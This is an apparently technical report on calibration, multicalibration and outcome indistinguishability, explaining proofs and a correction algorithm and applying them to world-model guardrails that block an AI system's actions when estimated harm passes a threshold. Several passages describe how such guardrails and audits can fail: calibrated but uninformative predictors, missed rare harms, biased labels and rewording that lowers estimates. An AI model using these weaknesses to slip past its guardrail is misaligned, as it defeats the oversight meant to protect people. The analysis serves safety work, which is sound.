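# Multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability and decision calibration as standards for AI predictors

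## What calibration checks and what it misses

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Meteorologists have long held rain forecasts to this standard, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to models that predict the probability of sepsis, a loan default or the next word of a text. But a calibrated forecaster can still be badly wrong about whole classes of cases. Since 2018, learning theorists have proposed stronger standards, the earliest of them out of concern for fairness between groups of people.

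### Definitions

A predictor is a function p that takes a case x, meaning everything recorded about a question, and returns a number p(x) between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The true probability is

p*(x) = E[ y | x ],

the chance of a yes given everything recorded about x. (E[ ] is an average over the cases the predictor faces, and the bar restricts it to cases that meet the condition after it.) The obvious aim is a p close to p*. But the values of p* never appear in any dataset, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out. Only the outcomes do. So one has to score the predictions against outcomes, or check their frequencies, or both.

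Scoring needs a loss ℓ(y, v), the penalty for having predicted v when the outcome was y. A loss is proper if, for an event whose true chance is q,

E[ ℓ(y, q) ] ≤ E[ ℓ(y, v) ] for every v.

In words, nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting anything other than the true probability. Squared error, (y − v)², is proper, and so is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Squared error also splits neatly:

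E[ (y − p(x))² ] = E[ (p(x) − p*(x))² ] + E[ (y − p*(x))² ].

The middle term is the predictor's distance from the truth. The last term is the randomness that would remain even if we knew p*. We can estimate only their sum from data, so a high loss may come from a poor predictor or from unpredictable outcomes.

Calibration, the frequency check, requires that

E[ y | p(x) = v ] = v for every value v that the predictor uses.

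Among cases given probability v, a fraction v turn out yes. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error,

ECE(p) = Σᵥ Pr[ p(x) = v ] · | v − E[ y | p(x) = v ] |,

which takes the gap between prediction and frequency at each value and averages the gaps, weighted by how often the predictor uses the value.

Gopalan and Hu prove that ECE equals the largest value of E[ b(p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ] over all functions b with values between −1 and 1. We can think of b as weights chosen by an auditor who is looking for a weighting under which the errors don't cancel. The auditor must choose each case's weight from its prediction alone, which explains most of what calibration misses.

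ECE is also rather fragile as a measurement. If a predictor gives 0.5 to two cases, one always a no and the other always a yes, its ECE is zero. Changing the two predictions to 0.499 and 0.501 raises the ECE to 0.499. Sorting predictions into bins, the common remedy, doesn't fix this, because the binned ECE in the same example is either zero or almost one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Smoother measures allow the auditor to use only weightings that change gradually with the prediction.

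Calibration justifies acting on predictions as if they were true. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew p* would carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain was at least 0.1. The same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) give an approximate version in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. If ECE is at most ε and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who takes the best response (the action that would be best if the prediction were true) does at most 2ε worse than with any other rule for turning predictions into actions. They also point out that the theorem compares the best response only with rules based on p(x), so the guarantee is weak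 if the predictions carry little information.

### A calibrated model that is wrong about every question

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 questions a 0.2 probability of a yes answer. Half of the questions have a 5% chance of a yes, and the other half have a 35% chance. About 25 of the first half and 175 of the second turn out yes, for a total of 200. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though none of the questions had a 20% chance of a yes.

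When a predictor gives every question a 20% chance, but half have a true chance of 35% and half 5%, its expected squared error is 0.16. Distance from the true probabilities accounts for 0.0225 of this, and the other 0.1375 is irreducible. An evaluator who sees only the total cannot distinguish this case from one in which every question has a true chance of 20% and the whole 0.16 is irreducible. The ECE doesn't reveal the difference either, because its auditor function depends only on the prediction, which is the same for every question, and the errors average to zero. If the auditor function c(x, p(x)) can also depend on the question, and equals +1 on the 35% half and −1 on the 5% half, the average weighted error is 0.15.

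Recalibration does not help either. In the draft textbook *Uncertain*, on uncertainty estimation, Roth shows that replacing each predicted value with the frequency observed at that value lowers squared error by exactly the squared calibration error. If the model had answered 0.3 throughout, recalibration would have lowered its squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. It could not lower the error further, because it gives every case with the same prediction the same new value.

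Users make worse decisions because of this difference. If the questions are about rain, the umbrella owner carries an umbrella every day, for an average loss of 0.08. If she knew which days had a 35% chance of rain, she would carry it only on those days, and her average loss would be 0.055. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar medical case, in which a disease-risk predictor is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to change the overall error much.

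In the extreme case, a constant predictor that gives every case the base rate, p(x) = E[ y ], is also perfectly calibrated. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. One forecasts a 50% chance of rain every evening, while the other forecasts either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated. Roth gives an algorithm that ignores the details of each case and still drives the expected squared calibration error towards zero over a long run of predictions, whatever the outcomes. Calibration is therefore not good evidence that a forecaster understands the cases she is predicting.

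People disagree about how much this counts against calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, quotes Juan Perdomo and Benjamin Recht as saying that calibration "doesn't mean much" apart from giving people a shared reading of the numbers. He replies that if two predictors are equally good at telling cases apart, the calibrated one guarantees better decisions. That seems right, but it takes the ability to tell cases apart as given, and that ability has to come from something other than calibration.

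### Probabilities of things that happen once

The simpler check of estimating p* and comparing predictions with it requires an event that can be repeated, such as a coin toss. A particular patient's five-year survival and rain tomorrow are not repeatable, as Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) observe in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. When doctors recorded little more than a patient's age and the outline of a tumour, they could sort patients into types and count the survivors in each. Once the record includes a genome, every patient is the only one of their type, with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Outcomes alone also cannot show whether chance is involved, because every p*(x) might be 0 or 1 under a rule too complicated for anyone to work out.

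Coarser groups make it possible to count outcomes again, but different groupings give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In an example of Dawid's, a student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his record in other subjects or from other students' records in statistics. Both estimates are defensible, and they will usually differ. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the general problem that each person belongs to many reference classes at once and somebody has to choose one. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies the same problem to calibration. If 20% of the people in a group who received a score of 0.2 have the predicted outcome, that is a fact about the group, and proponents of calibration offer no argument from that fact to what the score means for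 one member.

We can instead ask whether p passes tests that p* would pass. If p fails one, it is not p*, but passing shows only that the test found no difference. Collina and colleagues describe the approach as choosing simple tests that real probabilities would pass and that data can settle, such that passing them is enough for the intended use. A moderate amount of data can reveal a large average error. By a bound of Höltgen's, if predictions over a large pool are off by 0.2 on average, fewer than 0.4% of samples of 500 would show an average error below 0.05.

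Dawid orders checks of this sort by strength, without assuming that true probabilities exist. The weakest compares the average forecast with the overall frequency, and the next is ordinary calibration. The third tests calibration on subsets of days fixed in advance. If rain falls on alternate days, a forecaster who always says 50% fails when checked on every second day. The strongest allows any subset that can be selected using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. Two forecasters who work from the same information and pass every check of this last kind must agree in the long run. This result does not fully recover p*, because it leaves the forecast for any single day open. Also, no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass all these checks whatever the weather. A workable standard therefore has to require less than the full set and specify which checks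 it includes.

### When the estimate decides whether an action goes ahead

Relying on too weak a standard of calibration does modest harm in weather forecasting. It does more harm in a design that some AI safety researchers favour, which places a world model (a predictor of what would follow from an action) between an AI system and the world. The world model estimates the probability of serious harm from each proposed action, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate reaches a refusal threshold t. The works on calibration discussed above do not consider guardrails, so the application of their definitions to guardrails is this report's own.

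Suppose each of the 1,000 questions is "would this action cause serious harm?", with the same numbers as before, although a real threshold would presumably be far lower. With t at 0.25, a guardrail that uses the calibrated constant predictor allows every action, and about 200 cause harm. A guardrail that used the true probabilities would block the riskier half and let through about 25 harms. With t at 0.1, the guardrail with the constant predictor blocks everything, including the 500 actions with a 5% risk that the true probabilities would have allowed. No other threshold gives a better result, because a guardrail with a constant predictor must block all actions or none.

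Calibration allows an overestimate in one place to offset an underestimate in another. This is harmless for someone who only needs the total number of rainy days. But with a guardrail, overestimating risk stops useful work, while underestimating it lets through harm that may be impossible to undo.

### Five views of what to require

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a chosen class, including groups that overlap. Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a chosen class, given a case and an outcome, can distinguish real outcomes from ones generated by the predictor noticeably better than chance. Decision calibration is narrower and requires only that users in a chosen class can compute their true average loss from the predictions alone. Some researchers doubt that any separate requirement is needed, arguing that training a large network to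 low loss already removes the errors these checks would find. Others would rather have a cautious upper bound, which the probability of harm is unlikely to exceed, than an accurate estimate of that probability. This idea is associated with the Scientist AI proposal.

These views differ on several questions. One is the empirical question of whether ordinary training already produces the property. If it does, the extra methods are mostly unnecessary. Another is whether the builder knows what decisions people will make with the predictions. The builder may know this for a guardrail with a fixed threshold, but usually doesn't for a general-purpose model. Checking more groups or running more tests also takes more labelled data and computing, and labelled examples of serious harm are probably scarce.

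The checks can also miss the effects of change, because they use only questions whose answers are already known. A guardrail will have to judge new kinds of action, and its own verdicts affect which outcomes anyone can observe. Finally, two predictors can pass the same checks and still disagree about a particular case. Roth imagines a life insurer with two equally accurate models, one of which makes a policy for a customer named Bob look profitable while the other makes it look unprofitable. With a guardrail, the same disagreement could mean that one model blocks an action and the other allows it.

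## Multicalibration across overlapping groups of questions

Checking each half of the 1,000 questions separately would expose the predictor that gives them all a 20% chance. But in general we don't know in advance which groups to check, and once we know the outcomes, we can always find a set of questions on which the predictions were too high or too low. We therefore need a rule for which groups count. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, where they also introduced the term multicalibration and gave an algorithm that achieves it.

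### Which groups should count

The main example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. In one community, most people are poor and unlikely to repay. Lending there would bring little profit, so a learning algorithm may concentrate on other applicants and give everyone in the community the same low probability. The predictions can be perfectly calibrated on the community as a whole, but its creditworthy members still can't get a loan. Calibrating separately by race or gender doesn't help them, because they aren't one of the groups used for calibration.

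Suppose an auditor looks at the outcomes and finds a set of people who repaid more often than the bank predicted. The algorithm may have missed a pattern, or these people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues decide between the two by asking whether anyone could have picked out the set beforehand. They imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. Her complaint is unjustified because nothing known in advance distinguished A's sunny days from its rainy ones. It would be justified if, say, the sunny days had all followed evenings of high pressure and the forecaster had the pressure readings.

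Multicalibration therefore requires calibration on every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data, and on no others. This seems fair, because the builder of a predictor should be responsible for errors that a simple rule applied to the builder's own data would have revealed, but not for errors on groups that could be identified only in hindsight. Accuracy on every possible subset would require knowing the true probabilities, which no one can learn from a modest sample.

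These demands also never conflict, because the true probabilities p* satisfy all of them, however many overlapping groups we add. Some other fairness criteria lack this property. Balance, for example, requires among other things that people who repay receive the same average prediction in every group. The true probabilities are usually unbalanced, as the forecasts for the two cities are, and no predictor is both balanced and calibrated except in degenerate cases.

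### Definitions and the size of a group

Let C be a class of auditor functions c(x, p(x)) with values between −1 and 1. A predictor p is multicalibrated for C with tolerance γ if

| E[ c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ] | ≤ γ for every c in C.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. Multiaccuracy is the same inequality for functions c(x) that depend on the case but not on the prediction.

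A group corresponds to a function c that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside. If the group holds a share m of all cases, the expectation above is m times the average error inside the group. The inequality therefore allows an average error of up to

γ / m

within the group. With γ = 0.01, predictions for a group that holds half of the cases can be off by 0.02 on average. For a tenth of the cases the limit is 0.1, and for a hundredth it is 1, which is no limit at all. With γ = 0.1 even the constant 20% predictor passes on both halves, because γ/m is 0.2 and its error on each half is only 0.15. A value of γ therefore means little until we know how small the smallest important group is.

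Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing the same error in every group and including only groups above a minimum size. Roth takes a middle course and lets the allowed error grow as groups get smaller, in proportion to 1/√m. If one group is a hundredth the size of another, its allowed error is ten times larger instead of a hundred times. He uses this rate because the uncertainty in an average estimated from data grows at the same rate.

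A predictor can satisfy multiaccuracy while making plainly bad predictions. Suppose every case in a group has a true chance of 50%, and the predictor gives 0 to half of them and 1 to the other half. Its average prediction is right, so it satisfies multiaccuracy on the group. Multicalibration also lets c depend on p(x), so we can choose the c that equals 1 only on the members with a prediction of 0. The average error on those members is 0.5, so the predictor fails multicalibration.

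Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, place the two standards at the ends of a scale. They write the auditor function as c(x) · w(p(x)). If w is constant the result is multiaccuracy, and if w picks out narrow ranges of predictions the result is full multicalibration. Polynomials in p(x) give standards in between, which need less data than full multicalibration. Even the simplest of these, w(p) = p, rules out the overconfidence in the last example. If E[ c·p·(y − p) ] is zero for a group, then E[ c·p·p* ] = E[ c·p² ], and so

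0 ≤ E[ c·(p − p*)² ] = E[ c·p*² ] − E[ c·p² ].

Within the group, the average squared prediction is at most the average squared true probability. When the average prediction is also correct, the predictions can't be more spread out than the true probabilities. In the example, the average of p² is 0.5 and the average of p*² is 0.25, so the predictor fails.

If a predictor uses a great many distinct values, each for only a handful of cases, its predictions can be badly wrong at every value while the error for each combination of group and value, weighted by its share, stays below γ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by measuring the error relative to the size of each combination and exempting only the smallest ones. In the form used here, the class C must include functions that equal +1 at some predicted values and −1 at others within the same group. The errors at different values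 then add up, and the expected calibration error inside the group is at most γ/m.

### The correction algorithm

The algorithm takes any predictor and repairs it, and needs no access to how the predictor works inside.

1. Look for a function c in C with | E[ c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ] | > γ. If there is none, stop.
2. Call the expectation β, keeping its sign. Replace each prediction p(x) by p(x) + β · c(x, p(x)), and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
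3. Return to step 1.

If the algorithm stops, the result is multicalibrated by definition, but we still need to prove that it stops. Because groups overlap, correcting the predictions for one group can miscalibrate them for another, so the algorithm might cycle forever.

The proof tracks squared error. Write p′ for the new predictor before the cutting off. Then

E[ (y − p)² ] − E[ (y − p′)² ] = 2β · E[ c·(y − p) ] − β² · E[ c² ] = 2β² − β² · E[ c² ] ≥ β².

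The second step uses the definition of β, and the last holds because c² is never above 1. Cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1 only moves them closer to y, so it can't undo the gain. Every shift therefore lowers squared error by at least β², which is more than γ². Squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/γ² shifts. (If it starts by giving every case a prediction of one half, as in the original version, squared error starts at 0.25 and the limit is a quarter of that.)

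In the example of the 1,000 questions, the group with a 35% chance holds half of the cases and has an average error of 0.15, so β is 0.075 and the update raises the group's predictions from 0.2 to 0.275. Squared error falls by about 0.0084, from 0.16 to 0.1516, while the proof guarantees a drop of only 0.0056. A guardrail with a refusal threshold of 0.25 would now block the riskier half of the questions and allow the rest.

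Each further shift on this half closes half of the remaining gap. If both halves are in the class and γ is 0.01, the algorithm stops after six shifts, three for each half, with predictions of about 0.33 and 0.07. The general bound allows up to 10,000 shifts. Roth gives a version that shifts a group by its whole average error. This lowers squared error by exactly m times the square of that error, or 0.01125 in the example, and takes the 35% half to the right value in one step.

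The two halves don't overlap, and the problem is harder when groups do. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 questions are about economics and half are about events more than a year away, with 250 questions in each of the four combinations. The predictor again starts by predicting 20% for every question.

| Questions (250 of each) | True chance | Start | After shifting economics | Both groups exact on average |
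|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, long-range | 40% | 20% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Economics, short-range | 20% | 20% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Other topics, long-range | 0% | 20% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Other topics, short-range | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At the start, the average prediction is right for long-range questions and 10 points too low for economics questions. Raising every economics prediction by 10 points fixes the economics average but makes the long-range average 5 points too high. Correcting the long-range predictions then makes the economics average wrong again, though by less. Squared error still falls at every step, and the predictions settle at the values in the last column.

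Those values are multiaccurate on both groups, yet the prediction for long-range economics questions is still more than 13 points too low. The predictor is also no longer calibrated, because 40% of the questions with a prediction of 26.7% turn out yes. Multicalibration on the same two groups does better because it lets a corrector split each group by predicted value. After the first shift, long-range questions with a prediction of 30% turn out yes 40% of the time, and those with a prediction of 20% never do. The corrector can fix these separately, and three more shifts bring all four predictions to their true chances. This won't always work, because it depends on the intersection of the groups having a predicted value of its own.

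For multiaccuracy, the shifts add up, so their order doesn't matter, and Roth shows that one can find the final amounts directly by fitting one number per group with least squares. In the table, these numbers are +13.3 points for economics and −6.7 points for long-range questions. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the multiaccuracy algorithm to Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, whose work predates the name.) This shortcut isn't available for multicalibration, because each shift changes the predictions and therefore which cases belong to the groups defined by those predictions.

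### How large and how accurate the corrected predictor is

One might fear that a predictor which satisfies thousands of overlapping groups has to be enormously complicated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove otherwise. In their notation α is the error allowed inside a group and γ is the smallest share of cases that any group holds, so γ isn't the tolerance in this theorem. Suppose that a circuit of at most s logic gates can decide who belongs to each group. Then, whatever the true probabilities are, there is an α-multicalibrated predictor with a circuit of size

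O( s / (α⁴γ) ),

where O( ) leaves out a constant factor. The size depends neither on the number of groups nor on how complicated p* is.

The proof comes from the correction algorithm. Each shift adds to the predictor one copy of a group's circuit, a check on the current prediction and a stored correction. A shift may affect as little as a share α²γ of the cases, and it lowers squared error by at least α²/16 times that share, so the number of shifts is at most of the order of 1/(α⁴γ). The theorem is reassuring in principle, but with α = 0.1 and groups as small as 5% of cases, 1/(α⁴γ) is 200,000 even before the constant. Such worst-case figures can be far too high, as the six shifts above suggest.

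Accuracy doesn't suffer because the algorithm makes no shift that fails to lower squared error. A builder can train a network by any method, correct it, and end up with a lower squared error than before. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on the algorithm. Take any predictor h and sort the cases into bins of width λ by the value of h. If p is α-multicalibrated on these bins, then

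E[ (h − p*)² ] − E[ (p − p*)² ] ≥ E[ (p − h)² ] − (4α + λ).

So if p differs a lot from h, p must be closer than h to the truth by nearly as much. A multicalibrated predictor can therefore come within 6α of the best predictor in any chosen set, measured by squared distance from p*. Always predicting one half is never further than 0.25 from the truth by this measure, so the guarantee is informative only if α is below about 0.04.

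All of this assumes that we know the averages exactly, but in practice we estimate them from labelled data, so a shift that lowers squared error on the sample can raise it on new cases. This risk grows as the algorithm runs, because earlier results determine which groups it checks later. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, report a trade-off between calibration on groups and overall error, and recommend stopping the corrections early, using separate validation data to choose when. The claim that multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy is therefore safest when labels are plentiful.

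### Choosing groups for a world model

None of these works discusses world models, so what follows applies their definitions to a new case. The obvious ways to group questions are by topic, time horizon and type of action, such as sending a message, running code or spending money. People can name these groups in advance and have reasons to expect errors to differ between them. Questions can also be grouped by features of their text, such as length, language or whether they contain a negation. These features shouldn't affect the answer much, but they may well affect a model's errors.

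Groups can be generated automatically as well as listed by people. Ye and Li mention work by Detommaso and colleagues, who scored a language model's answers for the risk of fabrication, using groups based on clusters of similar texts and on annotations that a language model wrote. One could go further and include every group that a small neural network can pick out, which is the class Błasiok and colleagues study. Such groups can capture patterns that nobody thought of, but an engineer learns less from a failure on cluster 412 than from a failure on long-range questions about biology.

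Wherever the groups come from, the class should include their combinations, because checking two groups separately can miss an error in their overlap, as the table above shows. But combinations quickly become small. With 20 topics, 5 horizons and 10 types of action, there are 1,000 full combinations, each with 0.1% of the cases on average. To keep the average error in a group of that size below 0.05, γ has to be 0.00005, which raises the bound on the number of shifts to 400 million.

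Rare harms make this worse. Suppose a type of action makes up 1% of all proposals and one in 1,000 such actions causes serious harm. A world model that assigns each of these actions zero probability of serious harm misses all the harm, but its error, weighted by the group's share, is only 0.00001, so it passes at any larger tolerance. For a safety-critical predictor, it therefore seems better to derive γ from the smallest group and the lowest rate of harm that matter than to pick a γ that looks small.

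### The objection that the class decides everything

Critics can fairly object that the guarantee covers only the groups in the chosen class. Taken strictly, the argument about responsibility supports using the class of all groups that an efficient computation can identify. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that this class would leave no efficiently identifiable group unprotected. But searching such a rich class for a group on which the predictor fails is generally intractable, so a builder has to use a smaller class, which will leave out some groups that somebody could have identified. The builder can then meet the formal standard and still be at fault by the reasoning that motivated it.

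The protection extends somewhat beyond the listed groups. If two functions c₁ and c₂ pass with tolerance γ, then a·c₁ + b·c₂ passes with tolerance (|a| + |b|)·γ. The union of two groups that don't overlap therefore passes with tolerance 2γ, as does the complement of a group if the class also includes the group of all cases. A group that nearly matches such a combination gets most of the benefit, because the few mismatched cases can add no more error than their share of all cases. Ye and Li similarly conclude that, in the limit, the correction procedure gives the best predictor that one can build by adding up the available corrections, and that this predictor can be calibrated on a much richer set of functions than the original class. But a group unrelated to any of the listed ones gets no protection.

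A better reply is that the class of groups can grow. Anyone who suspects a problem can propose a new group, test it on labelled data and, if it fails, apply one more shift. The limit of 1/γ² shifts doesn't depend on the number of groups, so it also covers groups added later, as long as the cases still come from the same source. Dwork and colleagues later showed that multicalibration is equivalent to passing a set of tests for telling predictions from reality, so adding a group means adding a test. Being able to add groups is an advantage over a fixed checklist, but it works less well for irreversible harms, where it matters most, because testing a group requires outcomes that one would rather not wait for.

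A larger class can't make up for missing information either. If a bank records nothing about its applicants except the community they live in, no rule can pick out the creditworthy ones, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that their guarantee then has little meaning. Similarly, if a world model's record of an action leaves out who will receive the result, the true probability p* is an average over harmless and dangerous recipients, and a predictor can match that average on every group in the class.

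Multicalibration also doesn't correct for biased labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exclude this problem from the start and address only errors that arise in learning from the data. If graders overlook a subtle kind of harm and mark those actions as safe, p* becomes the probability that a grader reports harm. A multicalibrated world model will then underestimate that kind of harm, and checking it against the same labels can't reveal the error.

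## Outcome indistinguishability and the tests a predictor must pass

Dwork and colleagues define outcome indistinguishability (OI) in terms of an observer who tries to refute the predictor, whereas multicalibration starts from a list of groups. They argue that the most one can ask of a predictor is that no efficient observer can refute it by looking at outcomes. OI has four levels, which differ in how closely the observer may examine the predictor, and multicalibration matches one of them.

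### A predictor as a model of reality

We can use a predictor p to simulate an outcome ỹ for each patient x by tossing a coin that lands on yes with probability p(x). This gives a history of real patients with simulated outcomes. If p matched the true probabilities p*, simulated and real histories would follow the same distribution, so anyone who can reliably tell them apart has refuted p. If nobody can, no observation counts as evidence against p, even for a sceptic who doubts that any simple model could describe the disease.

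A distinguisher A is an algorithm that receives a case and an outcome and returns 0 or 1. For a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, OI requires

| Pr[ A(x, y; p) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(x, ỹ; p) = 1 ] | ≤ ε for every A in the class.

Here y is the real outcome, and the p after the semicolon stands for whatever access A has to the predictor. The left-hand side is A's advantage. The test is whether A returns 1 equally often for real and simulated outcomes, so a single result of 1 is neither a pass nor a fail.

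The predictor gives all 1,000 questions a 20% chance of a yes, when half have a true chance of 35% and half 5%. Suppose A returns 1 if the question belongs to the 35% half and the answer is yes. A then returns 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 on real answers and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on simulated answers. The advantage is the difference, 0.075, so the predictor fails at any tolerance below 0.075.

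Dwork and colleagues show that comparing predictions directly with the true probabilities is too strict a test. Suppose a distinguisher receives a real outcome together with either p*(x) or p(x), and returns 0 with a probability equal to the gap between the outcome and that number. If reality is deterministic, p*(x) always equals the outcome, so the distinguisher's advantage is exactly the average distance between p and p*. A predictor could pass this simple test only by closely matching p*, which is often impossible to learn. Running the test would also require the values of p*, which nobody has.

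### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues explain the levels with the example of a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each containing either the real outcome or a simulated one.

In no-access OI, the board gets nothing else. In sample-access OI, each file also includes the program's prediction for that patient. In oracle-access OI, the board can also run the program on any other patients, for example the same patient with a smaller tumour. In code-access OI, it gets the program's full code. Each level lets the board do everything the earlier levels allow, because it can ignore a prediction it doesn't need, look one up with a query, or run the code to answer a query.

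Letting the board see the predictions makes the test stricter. The overconfident predictor that satisfied multiaccuracy gave 0 or 1 to cases with a true chance of 50%. It passes no-access OI if its pattern of 0s and 1s is too complicated for the board to work out. Once the board sees the predictions, it can count the patients who survived despite a prediction of 0, who make up a quarter of the real files and none of the simulated ones.

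### Turning a distinguisher into a group and back

No-access OI matches multiaccuracy, and sample-access OI matches multicalibration. A group can be turned into a distinguisher A that returns 1 if the case is in the group and the outcome is yes, as in the example of the 1,000 questions. A's advantage is the group's share of all cases times the average error inside the group, so limiting the advantage limits that error.

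For the other direction, take any distinguisher A without access to predictions and define

δ(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0).

This is +1 if A returns 1 only for a yes, −1 if it returns 1 only for a no, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. When the chance of a yes is q, A returns 1 with probability A(x, 0) + q · δ(x). The term A(x, 0) is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so it cancels, and the advantage is

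| E[ δ(x) · (p*(x) − p(x)) ] |.

Since y averages to p*(x), this is the multiaccuracy condition for the auditor function δ. A distinguisher is equivalent to two groups, one with weight +1 and one with weight −1. If A also receives the prediction p(x), δ depends on it too, and the condition becomes multicalibration.

The correspondence also holds for auditor functions with fractional values if distinguishers can make random choices. Given a function c with values between −1 and 1, let A return 1 with probability (1 + c)/2 when the outcome is yes and (1 − c)/2 when it is no. Then δ, now a difference of probabilities, equals c, so the tolerance stays the same. Gopalan and Hu also treat ordinary calibration as a form of indistinguishability, for observers who see the prediction and the outcome but not the case.

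Translating OI into multicalibration requires a smaller ε if we want the same accuracy in every group, however small. Dwork and colleagues round the predictions to m values and ask for an error of at most α at every value within every group, except at values the predictor rarely uses there. Sample-access OI with ε = α²g/m guarantees this, where g is the share of cases in the smallest group. With α = 0.1, ten values and groups as small as 5%, ε has to be 0.00005. A predictor that passes at ε = 0.01 may therefore be far from multicalibrated in this stricter sense.

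The equivalence is still useful, because some requirements are easier to state as tests than as groups. For example, *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) builds its tests from the loss functions of the people who use the predictions.

### What each level costs

Dwork and colleagues construct OI predictors with a version of the multicalibration correction algorithm. Instead of a failing group, it looks for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε, then shifts the predictions along that distinguisher's δ by half the advantage. If every prediction starts at one half, the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) shifts by the same squared-error argument, or 33 for ε = 0.1.

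If each distinguisher has a circuit of at most s logic gates, a shift adds two copies of such a circuit, one for each possible outcome. For no-access and sample-access OI, the finished predictor therefore has size O(s/ε²), however complicated p* is. This is much smaller than the bound of order s/(α⁴γ) that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved for multicalibration, because ε limits the error averaged over all cases and so allows large errors in small groups. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, note that all known constructions of the stricter forms of multicalibration have complexity greater than 1/ε².

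Distinguishers with oracle access seem to create a circularity, because they query a predictor that doesn't exist yet. The algorithm avoids this by letting them query the current version. But each shift must then include a copy of the current predictor for every query, so with q queries the predictor's size grows by a factor of roughly q per shift. With ten queries and 33 shifts, it grows by a factor on the order of 10³³. The growth is worse with code access, because the distinguishers may grow along with the code they inspect.

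| Level | What the distinguisher receives | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Case and outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that case | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | Also answers to q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the predictor's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

In the last row, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and the distinguishers' size is at most a fixed power of d plus the length of the code. None of the four bounds depends on p*.

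Dwork and colleagues show that a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid the explosion. Their proof uses the problem of counting k-cliques, which are sets of k nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. It assumes that for some constant a > 0, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can count k-cliques among n nodes in fewer than about n^(ak) steps. If so, there are cases and distinguishers for which no predictor much faster than n^(ak) satisfies oracle-access OI with ε = 1/(100k). The distinguishers need only about n³ steps and n queries, whatever k is.

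The proof relies on tests that can query the predictor. Every 4-clique consists of a node and a triangle among that node's neighbours, so a test that couldn't count 4-cliques itself can query the predictor about the triangles around each node and add up the answers. Once the predictor passes the test on triangles, the next test can use its answers to check it on 4-cliques, which in turn makes 5-cliques checkable, and so on. A predictor that passes every test must therefore solve the hardest problem in the chain, even though each test takes little computation. The full proof also turns the counts into yes/no outcomes and allows for a predictor that is only mostly right.

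A second lower bound needs only the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory can't be solved in a modest amount of time, even with random choices. The conclusion is also weaker, because it applies only when ε shrinks as cases get longer, and to a source of cases that may take exponential time to simulate.

### Why auditors need to ask questions

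American courts often use programs that score people's risk, and there is debate about what outside auditors should be allowed to see. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if oracle access makes much stronger tests possible for the same amount of computing, auditors should at least be able to query the program, rather than only see a record of its past predictions.

The same argument applies to a world model behind a guardrail, although the paper doesn't discuss one. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance of harm to some proposed actions but 20% to the same actions when they are reworded, and 20% is correct. An auditor with query access can reword each action, query the model again, and find the cases where the two predictions differ. If these are a tenth of all cases, harm occurs in 20% of them in reality but only 1% of them in simulation, or 2% and 0.1% of all cases. An auditor who has only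 the log would need a copy of the model to find these cases.

Querying the predictor helps an auditor only if the queries depend on the case being judged. Dwork and colleagues prove that an auditor who explores the predictor beforehand, keeps a fixed-length summary and then loses access can do no better than sample-access distinguishers of the same size. By this measure, a single testing session before an audit, or a list of questions agreed in advance, adds nothing to what an auditor can detect from the record of predictions.

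This is a good argument for query access, but the proof uses an artificial chain of counting problems, so it shows that queries can matter a great deal but not that they usually do. Also, if no predictor of reasonable size can pass every test with queries, an auditor may find failures that no builder could have avoided. It would therefore be reasonable to demand query access for auditors without demanding that a predictor satisfy oracle-access OI for every efficient test.

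### When reality is deterministic but looks random

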